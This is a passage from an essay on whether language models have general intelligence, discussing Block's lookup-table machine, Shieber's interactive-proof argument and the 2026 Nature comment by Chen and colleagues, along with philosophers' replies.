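Another experiment produced a similar result. R&D World reports that AI agents, each given six days and $3,000, read the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. Reviewers rejected the papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes the failure to limits such as a lack of creativity and judgement.

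Yet *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics, and AI systems had already produced the mathematical proofs of 2026. Those problems came with a clear statement of what would count as a solution, whereas the failed research projects required the agents to decide which ideas deserved more work and when to abandon one. A physics interview includes many clearly specified problems but requires very few decisions of that kind.

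### What researchers expected

The record also contradicts what many specialists expected. In 2016, a few months after the Allen contest, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about when AI would reach various milestones. One was answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert when both could use the internet. The median estimate gave an even chance of this by about 2026.

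That forecast was reasonable, if perhaps a little cautious. It is hard to score exactly because the survey's examples were practical questions whose answers people could easily look up, such as why the lights dim when a microwave comes on, while GPQA's questions are much harder but multiple choice, with four options.

The same researchers expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a very difficult American mathematics competition, in about 34 years, and to fold laundry as well as a shop worker in under six. For those two tasks at least, they expected ordinary competence to come before technical knowledge, as it does in humans. AI can already settle open mathematical problems, more than two decades before the date the survey gave for the Putnam.

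The view of the Allen contest's winners is harder to judge. They thought a score of 80 per cent would require reasoning about meaning. Language models have scored far higher, so either they do reason about meaning in some way, or the questions required less such reasoning than the winners thought.

### How the order changes the argument

When a person explains field theory well, we assume that they can also remember a name overnight and close a suitcase, though the explanation adds little evidence for this. If 99 per cent of adults can do something, a judge can be 99 per cent sure that a stranger can do it before asking a single question. That confidence is based on a fact about people, which may not hold for machines. GPT-5 could do calculus but lacked this kind of memory, and a judge could have learned this only by testing both.

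The record therefore weakens one argument for the technical test, that a machine at graduate level must have mastered everything easier first.

People who say the test sets the bar too high are right that it demands more than most humans know. Their argument about how to define human-level AI doesn't depend on whether machines acquire technical knowledge or ordinary competence first. But the practical danger they warned of, that a machine equal to an ordinary adult would fail because it didn't know physics, hasn't arisen with language models. It could still arise with a machine that learns more like the child Turing imagined, from experience and with little reading.

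This record best supports the critics who think a pass is not enough, though their examples go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 was beyond every model in the spring of 2026 and nearly solved by September. An interviewer who wants to know whether a particular machine has ordinary abilities has to test that machine for them directly. One easy way to start is to come back the next day and ask what the conversation was about.

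## Whether good answers can establish general intelligence

Suppose the interviewer comes back the next day, and the machine remembers the whole conversation, knows which way the zip goes round the suitcase, and answers every new question about field theory correctly. If it never gives a bad answer on any subject, does that settle whether it is generally intelligent?

Shieber describes two views of intelligence. Some people think it is like a cold, which a child who wants to miss school can fake by coughing convincingly. Others think it is like fluency in Italian. Someone who has spoken perfect Italian for an hour can't be faking it, because speaking like that is what fluency is.

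Knowing physics seems to be like speaking Italian, in that performing well is enough to show that you can do it. A machine that correctly answers two hours of new questions about field theory can do graduate-level physics, however it works inside. It is less clear whether good answers are enough to establish general intelligence. The best-known argument that general intelligence also depends on how the answers are produced relies on a hypothetical machine that nobody could build.

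### Block's machine

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), set out to refute the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. He described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence:

1. Take every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour. There are an enormous number of them, but not infinitely many, because English has a finite number of words.
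2. A large team with a very large grant keeps only the sequences in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. For consistency, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types another sentence, C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

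An examiner usually catches memorised answers by changing the conditions of a problem, but the programmers of Block's machine have recorded answers for every possible change. If the judge asks what happens to the theorem about continuous functions when only fractions count as numbers, a good answer is already on the tape. Block nevertheless thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything clever it says, including its puns.

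Block thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence even though people designed it, just as children have their own although their parents produced them. Nor does he think an intelligent being has to think as we do. If we met Martians who traded with us and made films we enjoyed, and then found that their minds worked quite differently from ours, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Block excludes only processing as simple as his machine's. He thinks intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, though he admits he can't say much about what richness is.

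The argument therefore shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, but not that any existing machine is unintelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes even the first point, arguing that what matters is the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not of its processes.

### How fast conversations multiply

To gauge the machine's size, Block started from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

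A more economical version of the machine stores the conversations as a branching tree, with just one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's sentences then multiply:

| Number of remarks by the judge | Replies needed for the latest remark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 10³⁰ |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ |
| 8 | 10¹²⁰ |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

Physicists estimate that the universe can store about 10¹²⁰ bits of information, so even this version would need more storage than that by the judge's eighth remark, less than ten minutes into the hour.

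Block replied that this doesn't matter because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample can refute such a claim. He also thought that people might build something similar with a smaller vocabulary and a few conversational tricks like ELIZA's, since ordinary people get bored and ramble, and the machine only has to do as well as they do. He suggested too that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit inside a human head. Shieber answered that current physics rules this out, because the limit on how much information a region of space can hold applies however finely matter divides.

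### Shieber's interactive proof

Shieber accepts that the machine is logically possible, but he thinks a conversation can still show, beyond any practical doubt, that a judge isn't talking to such a machine. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science.

Suppose someone claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, and not the same network drawn in two ways. A sceptic who can't compare such big networks can still test the claim by secretly tossing a coin to choose one, shuffling its dots, and asking which network it was. If the networks are different, someone who can tell them apart will answer correctly every time. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue, and the answer can only be a guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers would convince the sceptic without a written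 proof.

Shieber treats conversations with a machine as similar rounds of questioning. A machine counts as having a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A judge chooses *k* conversations at random and passes the machine if it does well in more than three-quarters of them. The chance that a machine without the capacity passes is then less than e^(−*k*/16). That limit is about one in 500 for 100 conversations and about one in 10²⁷ for 1,000. For ten conversations, the formula allows a chance of up to 54 per cent, so passing such a short test is weak evidence of the capacity.

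He then works out how long a conversation must be to rule out a machine that has memorised all the replies. He assumes, generously, that the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits. At about five bits per word of English, a machine that filled the universe could store replies for a conversation of only about 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. If the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would still be only about 800 words.

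Language models are far smaller than Block's machine would have to be. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which Jones and Bergen tested, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits. By Shieber's measure, a lookup table of that size could cover only the first eight or nine words of a conversation. The model may well have memorised some famous passages, but it can't be handling long, unfamiliar conversations by looking up stored replies, as Block's machine would.

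These calculations assume that the judge chooses at random from all possible conversations, which no real judge does. Developers could prepare a machine for the subjects judges like, and it would then pass more often than the formula allows. But Shieber notes that a judge who adapts each question to earlier replies may catch a bad machine sooner. A transcript is also much weaker evidence than questioning the machine directly, because someone who reads an impressive interview about field theory can't tell whether the interviewer asked freely or kept to topics the developers had prepared.

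Shieber excludes memorisation, but he doesn't claim to have shown that passing proves intelligence, because some other unintelligent method might still work on a small machine. His example is a six-line program that talks to two judges at once and sends each judge's messages to the other. Both judges would have an excellent conversation because each would be talking to a person. Organisers can prevent this by isolating the machine, but there may be other methods that nobody has thought of.

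Block described a computer that could predict your replies by simulating your neurons. He thought even this machine was arguably unintelligent, since it would only be calculating what you would say. Many people would find this claim much harder to accept than his view of the lookup table. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that the claim went too far.

### The comment in *Nature*

In their comment of February 2026, Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence is the best explanation of what language models can do, without trying to rule out every other explanation. In passages quoted by Daily Nous, they point out that we infer that other people understand from how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and they write that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates."

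Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had already made the claim about earlier models, comparing them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The *Nature* comment set out a fuller argument and drew replies from philosophers and scientists.

Chen and colleagues informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, quotes their explanation that this takes enough breadth (ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance in those areas). Chen and colleagues set what counts as "enough" by pointing to clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

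Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is the Turing-test level, and Jones and Bergen's results count towards it. The expert tier includes something very like a broad technical test. Johnson reports that it requires PhD-level problem-solving, gold medals at academic olympiads, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Chen and colleagues say that the leading models have reached this tier. They don't require the superhuman tier for general intelligence, because few humans reach it either.

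Much of their case explains what general intelligence doesn't require. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no individual has either. A machine also doesn't have to think as people do or surpass them. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, a sympathetic response, identifies the question "which human?" as a trap in the usual definition. If the human is a composite of the best experts, no actual human qualifies. It adds that nobody expects a physicist to match Einstein or a biologist to match Darwin. Lead author Eddy Keming Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

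This reuses the argument that the technical test is too hard. On its own, that argument shows only that a machine may fail a demanding test and still have human-level intelligence. Chen and colleagues use it to remove requirements, and then argue that current models meet those that remain. But removing a requirement doesn't show that anything meets the rest.

So the conclusion that AGI has arrived depends on the positive evidence. Chen and colleagues say this evidence is stronger than what we usually require from people, whom we credit with general intelligence after a few minutes of conversation. Their critics agree that we require less evidence from people, but think we have good reason to.

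### What we know about the machine

The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave that reason in a comment at Daily Nous. He argued that we start from our own intelligence and credit others with it when we think they do something similar in a similar way. Having a normal human brain is good evidence of that. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but a glance is no longer enough if the shopper learns that many people have been making imitation fruit. Language models were built by engineers and didn't grow up or go to school, so Maudlin thinks it isn't prejudice to ask more of them. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, because it presumably evolved somewhat as we did.

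Suppose, for example, that a good conversation is ten times as likely from something with general intelligence as from something without it. Before the conversation, a judge is 99 per cent sure that a human stranger has general intelligence, but only 1 per cent sure that an unfamiliar machine has it. Afterwards, the judge should be 99.9 per cent sure about the stranger and 9 per cent sure about the machine. The judge gives the same weight to both sets of replies, so the difference comes entirely from what the judge knew beforehand.

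But this also supports Chen and colleagues' argument. If the machine does equally well in two more tests, each independent of the others, the judge should be about 91 per cent sure that it is intelligent. Enough good conversations can overcome the judge's initial doubt, but only if the judge thinks an unintelligent machine would be less likely to produce them than an intelligent one.

Maudlin seems to hold something close to this last view. When another reader asked whether performance alone could ever persuade him, he answered, "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not." He thinks the lookup table proves the point and that its size is irrelevant. He also says language models now show that an unintelligent system doesn't have to be larger than the universe to give generally good answers. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. His own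 test is also hard to apply because, as he says, we don't understand how we do it ourselves.

Vannacci (2026) makes a similar objection in *AI and the human mind*, published in *Nature*. He argues that the comment wrongly treats people and language models as two black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, and our concept of intelligence comes from human minds. But we designed language models, and we know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this already explains what they do, so there is no need to attribute understanding or intelligence to them. He accepts that AGI is possible in principle.

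Philosophers had much the same argument in the 1970s. Shieber recounts that James Moor defended Turing's test as a source of good evidence that a machine thinks, and that Douglas Stalker replied that a better explanation of the machine's answers was that it was merely following a computational procedure. Moor answered that intelligence was at least as good an explanation.

The two explanations may be compatible. "It predicts the next word" describes what developers trained the model to do, but explains little about how it predicts the next line of a proof that nobody has written before. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that researchers have built very capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci acknowledges that a model's complexity makes its individual steps hard to retrace. If so, we know its operating principle in about the same sense that we know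 brains run on electrical and chemical signals, and we still use intelligence to explain what people do.

Feser goes further and denies that the question is one of evidence at all. We know that stage magicians only simulate magic, however good the show, because their methods couldn't produce the real thing. In his view, computers likewise respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings. The comparison would be fair if we knew that computation couldn't produce understanding as surely as we know that sleight of hand can't produce magic. The analogy doesn't show that computation can't produce understanding, though Feser argues for that claim elsewhere.

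Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied to the comment with experimental evidence that people and models reach similar answers in different ways. When both rated the reliability of news sources, their verdicts often agreed. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models gave confident answers. This weakness would matter in a medical diagnosis. An interviewer could detect it by asking the machine how sure it is, so the finding supports asking better questions rather than abandoning conversational tests.

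### Bodies and goals

Daniel Story, replying at Daily Nous, found a different problem in the comment. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet they see an anthropocentric bias in the objection that language models have no bodies. They cite an alien who communicates by radio, a brain kept alive in a vat, and Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They conclude that "Motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence." Story argued that the alien might be intelligent but wouldn't have AGI as the comment defines it, because controlling a body is one of the core cognitive abilities of humans.

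Chen and colleagues could make the argument consistent by saying that moving isn't a cognitive task, or that it is one of the few exceptions that "almost all" allows. But the definition would then cover roughly what a person can do at a keyboard, so "human-level" would mean less than it seems to.

They treat goals the same way. They acknowledge that current models don't form independent goals, but compare them to the oracle at Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only answered when asked. A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that nobody has specified the task in a new, open-ended situation, so a *general* intelligence must be able to work out what is worth doing. Deutsch similarly asked for a machine that chooses its own problems. Another contributor to the discussion replied that companies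 don't want their products to develop unpredictable goals, and that researchers have already studied agents that set their own. The lack of goals may therefore be a product decision rather than a limit of the technology.

Chen and colleagues usually answer such objections by finding an intelligent being without the ability in question. David Duffy made a similar argument at Daily Nous. He compared the weaknesses of language models to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory, and argued that someone with such a condition can still be generally intelligent. These are good examples, but they involve different people. Hawking could barely move, but his memory was intact and he chose which problems to work on. No familiar case shows whether someone could lack movement, lasting memory and independent goals all at once and still be generally intelligent.

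Some philosophers conclude from this that the question has no single answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use the term "strange intelligence" for a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities. *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities and answers the question in the comment's title with both yes and no. If that is right, good answers show that a system has the abilities needed to produce them, and the argument over the word "general" is partly about which other abilities to count.

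### What would decide the question

On Leiter Reports, one participant asked what would convince the sceptics. Another suggested that many would hesitate less if a machine reliably handled every detail of every non-manual job and social interaction. But no person could do that, so requiring it would hold machines to a higher standard than people.

Some sceptics wouldn't accept any performance as evidence that a computer thinks. When readers of Feser's post asked whether there was anything in particular that computers would never be able to do, another reader answered that they had missed the point, because no performance, however impressive, would amount to thinking.

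For the others, the most useful evidence would combine new questions with an examination of the machine's internal workings. Many people suspect that language models only interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen. One contributor to Leiter Reports answered that with data as complex as text, virtually every new input lies outside the range of those examples. For example, if a model has seen 100 random numbers, a new one from the same source has about a 98 per cent chance of falling between the smallest and the largest. If each example instead consists of 1,000 independent numbers, the chance that every number in a new example falls within the ranges already seen is about two in a billion. The claim that a model only interpolates therefore means little without an explanation of what the model does between examples.

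Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that models contain circuits, or groups of connected parts, that support multi-step symbolic reasoning. Researchers can also change something inside a model and check whether its answer changes as it should. In the case of the continuous function, they could look for the part of the network that records whether the interval includes its endpoints, and reverse what it records. If the model then gave the counterexample that fits the altered condition, on problems the interviewer had just invented, it would be hard to argue that it was repeating a textbook.

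That is probably the closest thing to an observation both sides could accept. It would support Chen and colleagues, who infer intelligence from success at solving problems. Block should also give it weight, since he suspected that richness had something to do with abstract principles of learning and problem-solving. If the answers instead came from memorised passages, Chen and colleagues would have to stop using them as evidence, because an inference to the best explanation fails once someone finds a better explanation.

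Neither result would settle how broad the machine's intelligence is, since each experiment covers only the kind of problem that researchers have traced. Maudlin might also want to know whether the process resembles ours, which nobody can yet say. Vannacci asks for behaviour that a machine's known mechanism can't fully explain. But any reasoning circuit that researchers find becomes part of the known mechanism, so his condition will become harder to meet as they understand the machine better.
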